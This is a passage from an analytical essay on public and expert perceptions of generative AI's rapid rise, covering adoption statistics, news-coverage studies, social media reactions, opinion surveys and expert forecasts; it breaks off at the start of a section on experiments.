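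Adoption of each technology is measured from its first mass-market product: the IBM PC in 1981 for the personal computer, the opening to commercial traffic in 1995 for the internet, and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI. About 39% of respondents used generative AI two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the computer had reached 20% after three, the earliest point at which anyone could measure it (Harvard Gazette, 2024).

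Generative AI's lead over the computer came almost entirely from use outside work, where 34% of people used generative AI and 5% had used a computer by the equivalent stage. At work the two were about level, with 27% of workers using AI after two years and 25% using computers after three. Bick and colleagues suggest cost is one likely reason. A family in 1984 had to buy an expensive computer, and later a modem and a subscription to get online, whereas people can try ChatGPT for free on a device and internet connection they already have.

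The comparison also depends heavily on the start date. Bick and his co-authors acknowledge that three popular computers, including the Apple II, were on sale in 1977. If that is the start date, computers took seven years to reach 20% instead of three, and AI looks even faster by comparison. But AI's start date can also be moved back. The surveys took place a little over four years after June 2020, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3. Internet use rose from 20% in its second year to 60% in its seventh, and a straight line between those points gives about 38% at the same stage, almost the same as AI. If AI's start date is February 2019, with GPT-2, the internet was ahead.

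Those earlier dates are hard to defend as mass-market launches, and moving AI's start back without doing the same for the internet would be unfair. Dating every technology by the same rule is better than having no rule, though Bick and his co-authors chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT. But the rule starts AI's count on the day the overnight-success story says AI began, so it can't also be evidence for that story.

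The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* revises the estimate for late 2024 to 45% and describes adoption at work as faster than the computer's. At 45%, AI is modestly ahead of the internet if counting starts in 2020 and still slightly behind if it starts in 2019. A year later the share had risen by 10 percentage points to 54.6%, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025). The internet gained an average of 8 points a year between its second and seventh years, so AI built up most of its lead in its first two years.

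### Which series jumped

| Date | Best OpenAI model on Epoch's index | Who could use OpenAI's models directly | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | API customers | More than 300 applications a year earlier |
| January 2023 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | Anyone with a browser, free | 30 to 100 million people |
| November 2023 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | The same, with a better model for subscribers | 100 million a week |
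| December 2024 | 142.3 (o1) | The same | 300 million a week |
| August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | The same | 700 million a week |

Access jumped in a single day, and use jumped over the following weeks and then kept growing for years. The best available capability did not jump when ChatGPT launched, and most of the rise Epoch has measured since then came after the public had already decided that AI had arrived. This order of events suggests that easier access started the rush. News coverage and word of mouth must have added to it, but the dates don't show how much each contributed.

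These figures don't measure what people believed. Marta, the bookkeeper who caught the chatbot inventing a tax rule and never returned, would have counted as one visitor, the same as someone who was amazed by it. *The Adoption of ChatGPT* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) found that about a year after the chatbot's launch, half of the Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations had used it, but people can use a program every day without having an opinion about how fast it is improving.

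The capability series tracks the best model at each date, but people remember only the models they have tried. Someone who first used a chat assistant in 2025 started with a model that scored around 150, having never tried the weaker ones before it. To that person, AI seemed to arrive overnight, almost three years after ChatGPT's release.

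## What the news said before and after the release

People who didn't use ChatGPT in early 2023 could still form an opinion of it from the news. Some critics of the overnight-success story blame the press for it. Researchers can test part of that claim by counting what journalists published.

### How to code a sentence

The simplest form of content analysis counts how often a word appears. Another common method, sentiment analysis, uses software to label a text positive, neutral or negative. Both methods can miss who did what. For example, a report that AI caught a fraudster contains nearly the same words as a report that a fraudster used AI, and software might label both negative.

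Ryazanov and colleagues tried to get closer to the meaning with semantic frames. A semantic frame is a type of situation, with roles for the people and things involved. In one of their examples, "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" identifies the Warning frame. The artists fill the role of speaker, and using AI-generated images is the topic. Software labelled every sentence about AI this way, so the team could count how often these sentences contained a warning, or how often AI filled a particular role.

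The software records that somebody gave a warning, but the warning may not be about AI. For example, it would count "Investors warn that AI rules will cost jobs." Two members of the team each read and coded 400 of the danger-related sentences to find out what they described.

### Six months on either side of the launch

The articles came from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India. Eight of the sites are American, five British and five Indian. The team left out subscription papers such as The New York Times, so the sample is closer to what the general public reads than to what officials and academics read. The sample covers 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023 and contains 5,846 articles, with 49,120 sentences that mention AI.

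The monthly average rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after it. In their abstract, Ryazanov and colleagues call this a tenfold rise, but their own counts give a factor of 6.4. Even that could be too high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. They couldn't establish whether this affected the sample.

The average site went from about seven articles on AI a month to 47, but the increase varied widely between sites. Forbes already published more about AI than any other site in the sample, and its coverage still grew more than sixfold. BuzzFeed's roughly tripled. Only about 1% of Fox News's AI articles for the year appeared before the launch.

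Danger became a more common subject. The share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Part of this increase may have occurred because articles after the launch mentioned AI about a third more often, which gave each article more chances to include a word like "risk". A better measure, which doesn't depend on article length, is the share of all frames that were danger-related. It rose by about a quarter, from 1.76% to 2.19%. Warnings tripled as a share of all frames. The software found 37 in the first six months and 845 in the second.

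The two coders found a larger change in how often the danger-related sentences described AI as the source of the danger. They put the share at 35% and 31% before the launch, and at 64% and 67.5% after it. In the other sentences, AI was helping against a danger, or the risk was unclear or balanced by benefits. The coders agreed on more than three-quarters of the sentences in each period, and the rise is too large for their disagreements to explain.

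Much of the new worry was about specific uses, such as cheating in exams and writing fraudulent emails. But sentences about broad or unspecified dangers also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sample by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Readers can learn much more about what a chatbot does from a story about fraudulent emails than from a mention of "AI risk" without further detail. Even as worry grew, the share of articles mentioning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, stayed at about 1.9%.

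The share of sentences that gave AI a human-like role, such as thinking or speaking, fell from 3.22% before the launch to 2.33% after it. This is surprising, because a chatbot that answers in the first person should have encouraged journalists to write about AI as if it were human. One reason for the fall is that in the summer of 2022, when new image generators were popular, news sites often published pictures of what AI "thinks" celebrities will look like at 50, 60 and 70. Sentences of this kind made up more than a fifth of those that gave AI a human-like role before the launch, and leaving them out of both periods removes about two-thirds of the fall.

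Another reason is that the software counted only sentences in which the term "AI" filled the human-like role, so it left out phrases like "ChatGPT said." When Ryazanov and colleagues examined ChatGPT's roles separately, many of the most frequent involved communication, such as receiving a request or giving a reply. Some of the human-like language had probably shifted from AI to ChatGPT. The number of human-like sentences about AI still rose from 190 to 1,011 because there were so many more articles. An ordinary news reader would therefore have seen much more of this language, even though it was slightly less common within coverage of AI.

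### A decade of mostly good news

AI was already a regular subject in the news when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review mostly date the increase in coverage to between 2014 and 2016. In one of them, about 40% of all mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year. Another found that coverage in established English-language media declined after 2018.

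Most of those studies found the coverage positive overall, and some found it becoming slightly more negative over time. Reviewers disagree about the findings of the best-known study, Fast and Horvitz's 2017 analysis of 30 years of *The New York Times*. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a shift from optimistic to more critical coverage, while Ryazanov and his co-authors report that the discussion became much more optimistic after 2010. *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (Xian, Li and colleagues, 2024) says the study found that hopes for medicine and education had grown along with fears of losing control. If so, the other two reviews may each have described only half of the result.

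Xian and her co-authors also present a more positive picture of the period after the launch. They collected 24,827 English-language articles about language models, published between January 2018 and November 2023, and found their tone mostly neutral to positive. Business articles were the most favourable, while those about regulation and security ranged from neutral to negative.

This does not necessarily contradict the rise in danger-related frames, because the two studies measured different things. An article can praise a product and include one sentence about fraud, so news about AI could mention danger more often without becoming negative overall. Even after the launch, more than half of the articles in Ryazanov's sample contained no danger-related frame. The studies also used different sources. About one in eight of the items that Xian and colleagues analysed came from PR Newswire and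 Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases, and companies seldom describe their own products as dangerous.

### Different countries, different worries

American and Canadian news organisations covered AI more cautiously than those in China, India and the Middle East. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used language models to infer the morals of 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language news organisations across these regions between January 2022 and September 2024. The morals of North American articles were more often about scepticism, risk, greed and bias, and less often about progress, prosperity or cooperation.

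To test whether this reflected a particular fear of AI, Piper and Pearman added 4,000 articles that were not mainly about AI. They estimated that a North American article had a 33.1% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 40.8% chance if it was about something else. In the other regions, an article about AI had a less than 15% chance of being negative. North American coverage of AI was more negative than coverage of AI elsewhere, but less negative than North American coverage of other subjects.

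North American articles about AI were also 15.1 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' general tone. This adjustment is harder to interpret than the comparison with other news. An article may be negative because it warns about AI, so removing the effect of tone could also remove real concern. The comparison's main weakness is that English-language outlets in China or the Middle East may not resemble what most people there read. The optimism could still be real, since *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites a study of Chinese state-aligned media that found national pride and almost no mention of risk.

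The harms reported in the news also differed by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) categorizes the harms described in English-language articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The table gives the share of each country's articles that reported each type of harm.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
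|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

In all six countries, the press paid least attention to the risks of relying too much on AI or losing control over one's own decisions, though ordinary users of chat assistants face these risks every day. Britain had the highest share of articles mentioning them, at only 10.8%.

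Within the United States, Allaham and colleagues found that malicious use of AI appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets, both higher than in outlets closer to the center. Right-wing outlets wrote about governments using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI spreading far-right conspiracy theories. On the safety of AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to describe chatbots whose guardrails broke easily, while right-wing outlets wrote about human extinction. Two Americans who told a pollster that AI worried them could therefore have had different dangers in mind, one thinking of systems that work too badly and the other of systems that work too well.

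The team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it had selected, partly because of paywalls, so the exact percentages matter less than the broad differences.

### What people posted in the first two months

*Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) examined 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users between its launch and 1 February 2023. A language model judged each tweet's stance and, where the user's profile gave enough information, inferred the user's occupation and country. About 51% of the tweets were neutral and 31% positive, which leaves 18% negative.

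People whose jobs require programming joined the conversation early, and those whose jobs require advanced mathematics were more positive. People whose jobs depend on writing joined later and were less likely to be positive. An episode on 10 December shows why. A user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and many writers, editors and art directors responded angrily, objecting on ethical grounds and fearing that such tools would devalue creative work.

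National culture also mattered, though less predictably. Rauchfleisch and colleagues used published country scores for individualism, roughly how far people put their own interests before those of a group. Users in more individualistic countries tweeted about ChatGPT earlier but were more negative about it, whereas an earlier American survey had linked individualism to more favourable views of AI. Users in countries where people are less comfortable with uncertainty were less likely to be positive. A country's score is a poor guide to any one person in it, and many users' countries and occupations were unknown.

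Tweets about ChatGPT became less positive over the two months, and Rauchfleisch and his co-authors argue that this was mainly because sceptics joined late, rather than because enthusiasts changed their minds. They found that people who joined later were less positive on average. But they calculated this from one average score per user, which can't show whether early enthusiasts became more critical over time. They are still right that a change in the tone of a conversation is poor evidence that anyone's opinion has changed, because different people may be talking. In the first weeks, the conversation leaned towards people with technical jobs, who had more to gain from ChatGPT than writers did.

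The number of tweets about ChatGPT fell in mid-December and rose again in January, after business news about Microsoft's investment and a planned paid version. By then, people had already been using the program for more than a month.

Public response and capability also diverged in later releases. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release it covered, with the share of negative posts up by 10.3 points. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on Epoch's index than any earlier OpenAI model. Users presumably judged it against their expectations.

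### Who gets quoted, and about what

After ChatGPT's launch, reported speech made up a larger share of news about AI. Frames for somebody saying something rose from 2.5% to 3.5% of all the frames that Ryazanov and colleagues counted, and frames for leaders, such as chief executives and politicians, rose from 0.6% to 1.1%. Frames for what something is able to do stayed at about 2.2%. These counts don't measure how well an article explained the technology, since "ChatGPT can write poems" counts as much as a careful account of how it writes them.

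Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence* found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times articles it analysed worked in commercial technology. The people the newspaper called experts on what a technology could do usually came from the industry, while academics and campaigners more often appeared as sceptics, whatever they had argued. However, not everyone who works for a technology company builds advanced AI systems.

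Academics were a minority among sources before ChatGPT as well. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, a 2019 Reuters Institute factsheet, cites an earlier finding that they made up about 17% of the sources in news articles on AI. Among the most cited AI researchers in Britain and the United States, the top ten received 70% of the news mentions, so the expert opinion that newspaper readers saw often came from a few prominent people. Xian and colleagues cite a study that found ordinary citizens' views notably absent from the coverage.

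The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research from several countries, most of it from before the boom in generative AI. One Canadian report found that the news generally covered AI as a business story more than as a science or technology story, with very few critical voices. The focus on business may have lasted, since Lee and Park's *Framing Generative AI* (2026) found that The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal discussed the social and economic impact of generative AI more than its cultural or political impact. Such articles can leave readers with little idea of what the software does.

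The press did write about what AI could do, often in excited terms. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (Pedersen, 2024) examined 55 articles from The Economist and Canada's The Globe and Mail that mentioned ChatGPT and used words connected with education or research. Pedersen found a theme she calls the "overwhelming scope of capabilities" in 27 of them, and a theme of vulnerability, fear and existential risk in 19. She counts both awe and dread as hype, since both exaggerate what the technology is about to do. The sample is small and the themes depend on her interpretation, so the counts don't show how common hype was in the press generally. Pedersen also noticed that some of the alarm came from AI scientists and company heads talking about their own products, so in those cases journalists were reporting insiders' fears.

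*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) combines 371,312 newspaper articles and 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts with 57 interviews with AI professionals. It identifies three recurring debates: whether AI comes from rules that people write or from abilities that emerge as systems grow, whether it is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up its development or slow it down. An article can take a side in any of these debates without giving readers a way to check what a current system does.

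The interviews, held in 2021 and 2023, suggest that knowing someone in the field didn't necessarily help outsiders understand it. Some professionals greatly simplified their work when they described it to their families. One said she sold data, and another let his relatives believe he did something like software engineering. Several professionals found the pace hard to follow themselves, though they had worked with AI before ChatGPT. In 2023 an AI policy specialist said he was having difficulty "thinking beyond the weekend", and a manager said that skills went out of date overnight. Anthis and colleagues recruited their interviewees through LinkedIn events, and many were managers, so they can't represent researchers at the leading laboratories.

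### Whether the news created the story

The counts support part of the charge against the media. Coverage multiplied within months, it contained more warnings, and many of the new threats it described were vague. To readers of some outlets, AI did seem to come from nowhere. If the sample is representative of Fox News, its regular readers had seen almost nothing about AI in the six months before the launch and a great deal in the six months after. All five Indian sites had published very little about AI before November 2022 and then increased their coverage about tenfold. These outlets may have contributed to the impression of overnight success more by publishing so little about AI in 2022 than by publishing breathless articles in 2023.

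But none of these studies counted how often journalists presented ChatGPT as an overnight success. They measured danger, hype and sentiment, which don't show whether an article described ChatGPT as a sudden advance. An alarming article could still mention that GPT-3 came out in 2020. A direct test would count how many articles from December 2022 mentioned an earlier language model. Until someone does this, the claim that the press presented AI as sudden rests on examples.

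Articles and Google searches both rose sharply around the end of November, when ChatGPT opened to the public. News may have sent people to the website, but editors may also have commissioned articles because so many people were using it, or the press and the public may have responded to the launch independently. Monthly totals can't separate these possibilities, particularly when a product spreads within days. Ryazanov and colleagues are confident that the release caused the surge in coverage, but acknowledge that their method can't establish causes.

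Even a complete record of press coverage would not show how it affected readers. People skip articles, choose outlets that suit them and interpret what they read through their own experience. Marta, the bookkeeper, could have read twenty stories about how much ChatGPT could do and still trusted the tax rule it made up for her. Researchers have to ask readers to find out whether coverage changes their beliefs.

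## How opinions moved in surveys taken before and after the release

To tell whether ChatGPT changed people's minds, researchers need to know what people thought before it came out. A few teams happened to ask about AI in 2021 or 2022 and then asked again after the release.

Most of these surveys used repeated cross-sections, with a new sample each time. If 37% of people worried about AI in one year and 52% did two years later, a repeated cross-section would show a rise of 15 points. A panel, which surveys the same people each time, could also show whether 15% started to worry and nobody stopped, or whether 30% started and 15% stopped. Opinion is much less settled in the second case. However, some people drop out of panels between rounds, and people can learn that an unfamiliar program exists from being asked about it.

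Neither design can isolate ChatGPT's effect, because GPT-4 came out less than four months later and news coverage of AI multiplied over the same period. Researchers can compare people who used the chatbot with people who didn't, but the two groups may have had different opinions before the launch.

### American concern rose once

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The table gives the percentage who were more concerned than excited, as reported in McClain and Park (2026), *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*.

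| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 41 | 43 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 | 34 | 43 | 45 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 | 48 | 59 | 61 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 | 47 | 56 | 59 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 | 48 | 52 | 56 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 47 | 59 |

Nearly all of the overall rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when the share of people with mixed feelings fell from 46% to 36% and the share who were mainly excited fell from 15% to 10%.

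Pew's table dates the surveys only by year, but the month of the 2022 survey matters. If Pew asked the question in December, concern had hardly moved even though ChatGPT already had more than a million users. The rise would then have come with the months of news and wider use that followed, rather than with the launch. If Pew asked earlier in the year, the launch is one of several events that could explain the rise.

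Overall concern about AI among Americans has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. It had risen in a year when Epoch's capability index was improving at its usual pace, then levelled off when the index began improving faster, so concern doesn't closely follow what the best models can do.

Although the total stayed steady, concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2023 and 2026 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. Little of that fall came from younger people ageing into the group. About a fifth of those aged 50 to 64 in 2026 had been in their late forties in 2023. If they were then as worried as other people aged 30 to 49, their arrival would have lowered the figure by only about two points. The rest of the fall presumably came from people changing their minds, though Pew's yearly totals can't show which people did.

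Fear for jobs may explain the change among adults under 30, but job fears and overall concern did not move together in every age group. The share of adults under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, that share also rose, from 69% to 72%, but their overall concern fell by nine points, perhaps because they expect to retire before the losses reach them.

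Like Pew's question, a newer one about pace is about how people judge AI. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". As with Marta, the bookkeeper, people who gave that answer could hold almost any forecast. They don't necessarily disagree with insiders either, since leaders of companies building frontier models were calling for a slowdown by then.

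### Less willing to let AI decide

The Swiss also became more negative about AI, though the survey that shows this asked about uses of AI quite different from ChatGPT. For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and another sample of 1,488 in July and August 2023. They asked how acceptable it would be for an AI system to make each of seven decisions: identifying fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner.

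Across the seven decisions, the share of "not acceptable at all" answers about AI rose from 24% to 30%, and the share of "definitely acceptable" answers fell from 13% to 10%. The shares of milder answers hardly changed. Baumann and colleagues also asked how such decisions should be made. The share of answers in favor of humans deciding without any AI rose from 18% to 26%. A combination of human and machine remained by far the most popular choice, though its share fell from 72% to 67%.

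None of these decisions involves a chatbot. Respondents were told to think of systems such as Amazon's Alexa, product recommendations and facial recognition, and to leave out the superhuman machines in films. The release of ChatGPT presumably didn't make software that scores loan applications any worse. One explanation is that people applied what they had heard about chatbots to AI in general. Baumann and colleagues suggest another, that the public's idea of what counts as "AI" had changed, so the same question meant something different in 2023.

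The researchers also think that news about chatbots' errors and biases probably contributed. The share of Swiss news that mentioned AI had tripled, but they didn't analyse what those articles contained, and they acknowledge that their surveys can't identify causes.

By the later survey, 96% of the Swiss respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. Having heard of ChatGPT is only a small part of knowing what AI can do, and some people may claim to recognise any name an interviewer mentions. Still, this high awareness didn't make the Swiss more favourable to AI.

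The averages hide differences between groups. University graduates' acceptance stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's did so only for loans. Much of the change came from people who had been more sceptical of AI to begin with.

### Officials wanted rules sooner than they changed their forecasts

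American local politicians changed their minds about regulation more than about AI's effects. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. The share who agreed that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. The party mix can't explain the overall rise, because the 2023 sample contained slightly more Republicans, who were less supportive of regulation in both years.

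Hatz and colleagues also asked the officials how they expected AI to affect jobs, surveillance, misinformation, mental health and many other areas between 2025 and 2050. They found no statistically significant change in any of these expectations. ChatGPT may have made AI seem more urgent to the officials without changing what they thought it would do. Many already expected more surveillance and fewer jobs, but these problems may have seemed remote until constituents began talking about ChatGPT and made them a political concern.

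The survey may also have been too small to detect changes in these expectations, and it could easily have missed a modest shift in those about jobs. Every official answered the question about regulation, but each saw only some of the items about specific effects, which kept the questionnaire short. The team also applied a stricter standard of proof because it was testing many items at once.

The officials appeared to become more pessimistic about AI's overall effects. In 2022, 35% expected the effects up to 2100 to be negative, compared with 55% in 2023. However, the survey also used this question to measure the result of a built-in experiment, so some answers may reflect the experiment rather than the officials' existing views. The change in support for regulation is better evidence that opinions moved.

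More than half of the local government officials said they wouldn't feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI.

### What Danish users thought before there was anything to use

Researchers in Denmark asked the same 5,899 people in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2024 whether the benefits of using AI in healthcare outweigh the risks. The share who thought the benefits were greater fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who thought the risks were greater doubled from 3.3% to 6.7%. In 2024, 20% said they had used ChatGPT.

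In 2024, ChatGPT users were more positive about AI than non-users, but much of the difference reflects who decided to try the program. In 2022, before ChatGPT existed, 62% of future users already thought the benefits were greater, compared with 35% of the others. The 2024 answers alone could have suggested that using ChatGPT had made people more positive.

Among people who had been unsure in 2022, 29% of those who had used ChatGPT thought by 2024 that the benefits were greater, compared with 14% of those who hadn't used it. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting the sample to resemble the wider population, the researchers estimated that users had about three times the odds of moving to this view rather than remaining unsure. Among people who already had an opinion, ChatGPT use was not clearly linked to becoming more positive or more negative, but users were less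 likely to become unsure.

The result for people who were initially unsure is based on 226 ChatGPT users, 65 of whom changed to a positive view. In the unweighted data, unsure users were also more likely than unsure non-users to decide that the risks were greater, so trying ChatGPT may help people form an opinion, whether positive or negative. People who try a chatbot may also follow other news about AI, which could have shaped their opinions instead.

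The panel was far from typical. Users were 61 years old on average and non-users 66, and about half of the panel had diabetes because the project was set up to study that disease. One in five still hadn't heard of ChatGPT in 2024. It is unclear whether ChatGPT affects a 25-year-old's opinion in the same way, particularly since young Americans were becoming more worried about AI while using chatbots widely.

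### Dutch readers and the articles they could have seen

The closest test of the media's influence outside an experiment is *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025), which combined a Dutch panel survey with 2,056 articles about ChatGPT that major Dutch news outlets published between January and October 2023. The researchers wanted to know whether the press was starting a moral panic, a period of intense and mostly negative public debate about a supposed threat to society.

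To estimate how much news about ChatGPT each person had seen, the team multiplied the number of days a week the person read each outlet by the number of articles the outlet had published about it in the previous four weeks, then added up the results. For example, if a newspaper had published 10 such articles and a website 20, someone who read the newspaper five days a week and the website two days a week would score 5 × 10 + 2 × 20 = 90. The team used the logarithm of this score so that a few very heavy readers wouldn't dominate the results.

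Software then labelled each sentence mentioning ChatGPT as positive, neutral or negative about it, and the team used these labels to produce similar scores for the tone of what people had probably read. A human coder checked 100 sentences and agreed with the software fairly well.

In January and February 2023, when the survey's questions about ChatGPT began, 56% of the 1,212 respondents had heard of it. By September and October, 88% had, though only 750 people were left in the analysis. In each round, the team compared heavier and lighter news readers among people who hadn't previously heard of ChatGPT. Its model predicts that 54% of those with high news exposure would have learned about the program, compared with 45% of those with low exposure, if the two groups were alike in age, education, social media use and several other respects. High and low exposure here mean one standard deviation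 (a typical distance from the average) above and below the average.

Education made a larger difference than news exposure. The team estimated that highly educated people's odds of learning about ChatGPT were about 2.5 times those of people with a medium level of education. A rise of one standard deviation in news exposure multiplied the odds by only about 1.2.

The timing also weakens this result. About 70% of the respondents who learned of ChatGPT during the study had already done so by the first round of questions. Some of them must have heard of it in December, but the team counted articles only from January onwards. Those articles came too late to inform these people, although an outlet that wrote a lot about ChatGPT in January may well have done so in December too.

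Respondents rated whether ChatGPT would make society worse or better on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.58 in the first round, 3.32 in spring and 3.59 in autumn, a little below the neutral midpoint of 4 each time, with no sign of growing alarm. The tone of the news had no detectable effect on these opinions, as people who read outlets with more negative coverage didn't become more negative than people who read more favourable ones. Coverage also didn't become more negative over the year, so Dubèl and colleagues found no moral panic in either the press or the public.

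The study could have missed small effects, since its margin of error allows for a change of up to about a tenth of a standard deviation in opinion for each standard deviation of exposure to positive or negative news. The exposure scores were also rough, because the team knew which outlets people usually read but not which articles they opened. Since there was no panic, the study couldn't show what the press does during one.

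The Swiss became less accepting of AI, while Dutch opinion of ChatGPT ended 2023 about where it began. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the Swiss team first asked its questions a year before the launch and the Dutch team began about two months after it. The Dutch survey would have missed any shift in opinion during those first weeks. The Dutch averages also came from a changing group, because the team asked for an opinion only from people who had heard of ChatGPT, and those who learned of it late may have thought differently from those who learned early.

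The Dutch findings are mixed on the charge that the media created the overnight-success story. News reports probably helped people find out that ChatGPT existed, but there is little sign that they influenced people's opinions of it. The survey had no question about whether people believed AI had arrived suddenly, so that part of the charge is untested.

### Researchers moved their dates too

People inside the field changed their expectations as well. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asks them when there will be "high-level machine intelligence". The *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption.

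In 2016 the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the series. The table gives the later forecasts and the answers to a similar question about when machines could fully take over every occupation.

| Survey | Researchers in the analysis | Even chance: every task | Even chance: every occupation |
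|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date by which researchers expected AI to be able to do every task came forward by only two years between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by twelve years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which were taken before and after ChatGPT's release. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that the questions were nearly identical, so a change in wording can't explain much of the shift. The later survey had almost four times as many respondents, which may have changed the mix of researchers somewhat. But the date by which they expected AI to be able to do every occupation also came forward, by 48 years.

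Epoch's index rose by roughly its normal amount between March 2022 and March 2023, yet the researchers brought their forecast forward by more than a decade. Many of them must have found something in that period surprising, because one more year of the progress they were used to should have left their forecast about where it was. This complicates the usual correction to the overnight-success story, which is that people in the field had simply been watching steady progress for years.

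It is less clear what surprised the researchers. ChatGPT may have shown academics who rarely used the API how well a tuned model could follow instructions. GPT-4, released in March 2023, well before the October survey, may have mattered more. Some researchers may also have expected ChatGPT's popularity to attract money and people to the field and speed up research, in which case the public's enthusiasm changed the insiders' forecasts. The dates fit all three explanations. The respondents, who had published at academic conferences, also differed from OpenAI's staff, who had used these models for longer and were surprised mainly by the public's response.

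In the December 2024 survey, the date moved another five years earlier in about fourteen months, soon after progress on Epoch's index had sped up. Pew's measure of American concern barely changed over roughly the same period. The median researcher, however, put the chance of future AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. This doubling may exaggerate the change in opinion, because people tend to give round numbers, and a fairly small shift in their answers can move the median from one round number to the next.

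The exact dates deserve much less trust than the direction in which they moved. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person could presumably also do every job, but researchers in the 2024 survey forecast the first for 2042 and the second for 2098, 56 years later. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey can't fully explain the gap.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such effects of wording among the known weaknesses of expert surveys. It also warns that these surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field. A combined date can hide deep disagreement. In a separate 2025 survey that the review describes, a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a famous set of very hard mathematics problems) by 2040, while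 another quarter gave it only 30%.

AI Impacts' sample may skew toward later dates. In the 2024 round it invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in 2023, and about 10% responded. Companies that build frontier models have been publishing less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from, so their staff are probably underrepresented. If they expect faster progress than academics do, a survey of everyone who builds or studies advanced AI would have produced an earlier date than 2042.

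The answers behind the 2042 forecast were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published it in September 2026. By June 2026 the best score on Epoch's index had risen by another 20 points, and researchers may have changed their forecasts again in response.

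## Experiments on what changes people's beliefs about AI

Surveys from before and after ChatGPT's release show that opinions of AI changed, but not why. In an experiment, researchers decide who reads an article or uses a chatbot, so they can separate its effect from everything else happening at the time.

### Why researchers draw lots

Suppose a team wants to know whether an article about AI makes people worry more. Each person has two possible worry scores between 0 and 10, one if they read the article and one if they don't. The table shows both for four invented people.

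| Person | Without the article | With the article | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Ben | 7 | 7 | 0 |
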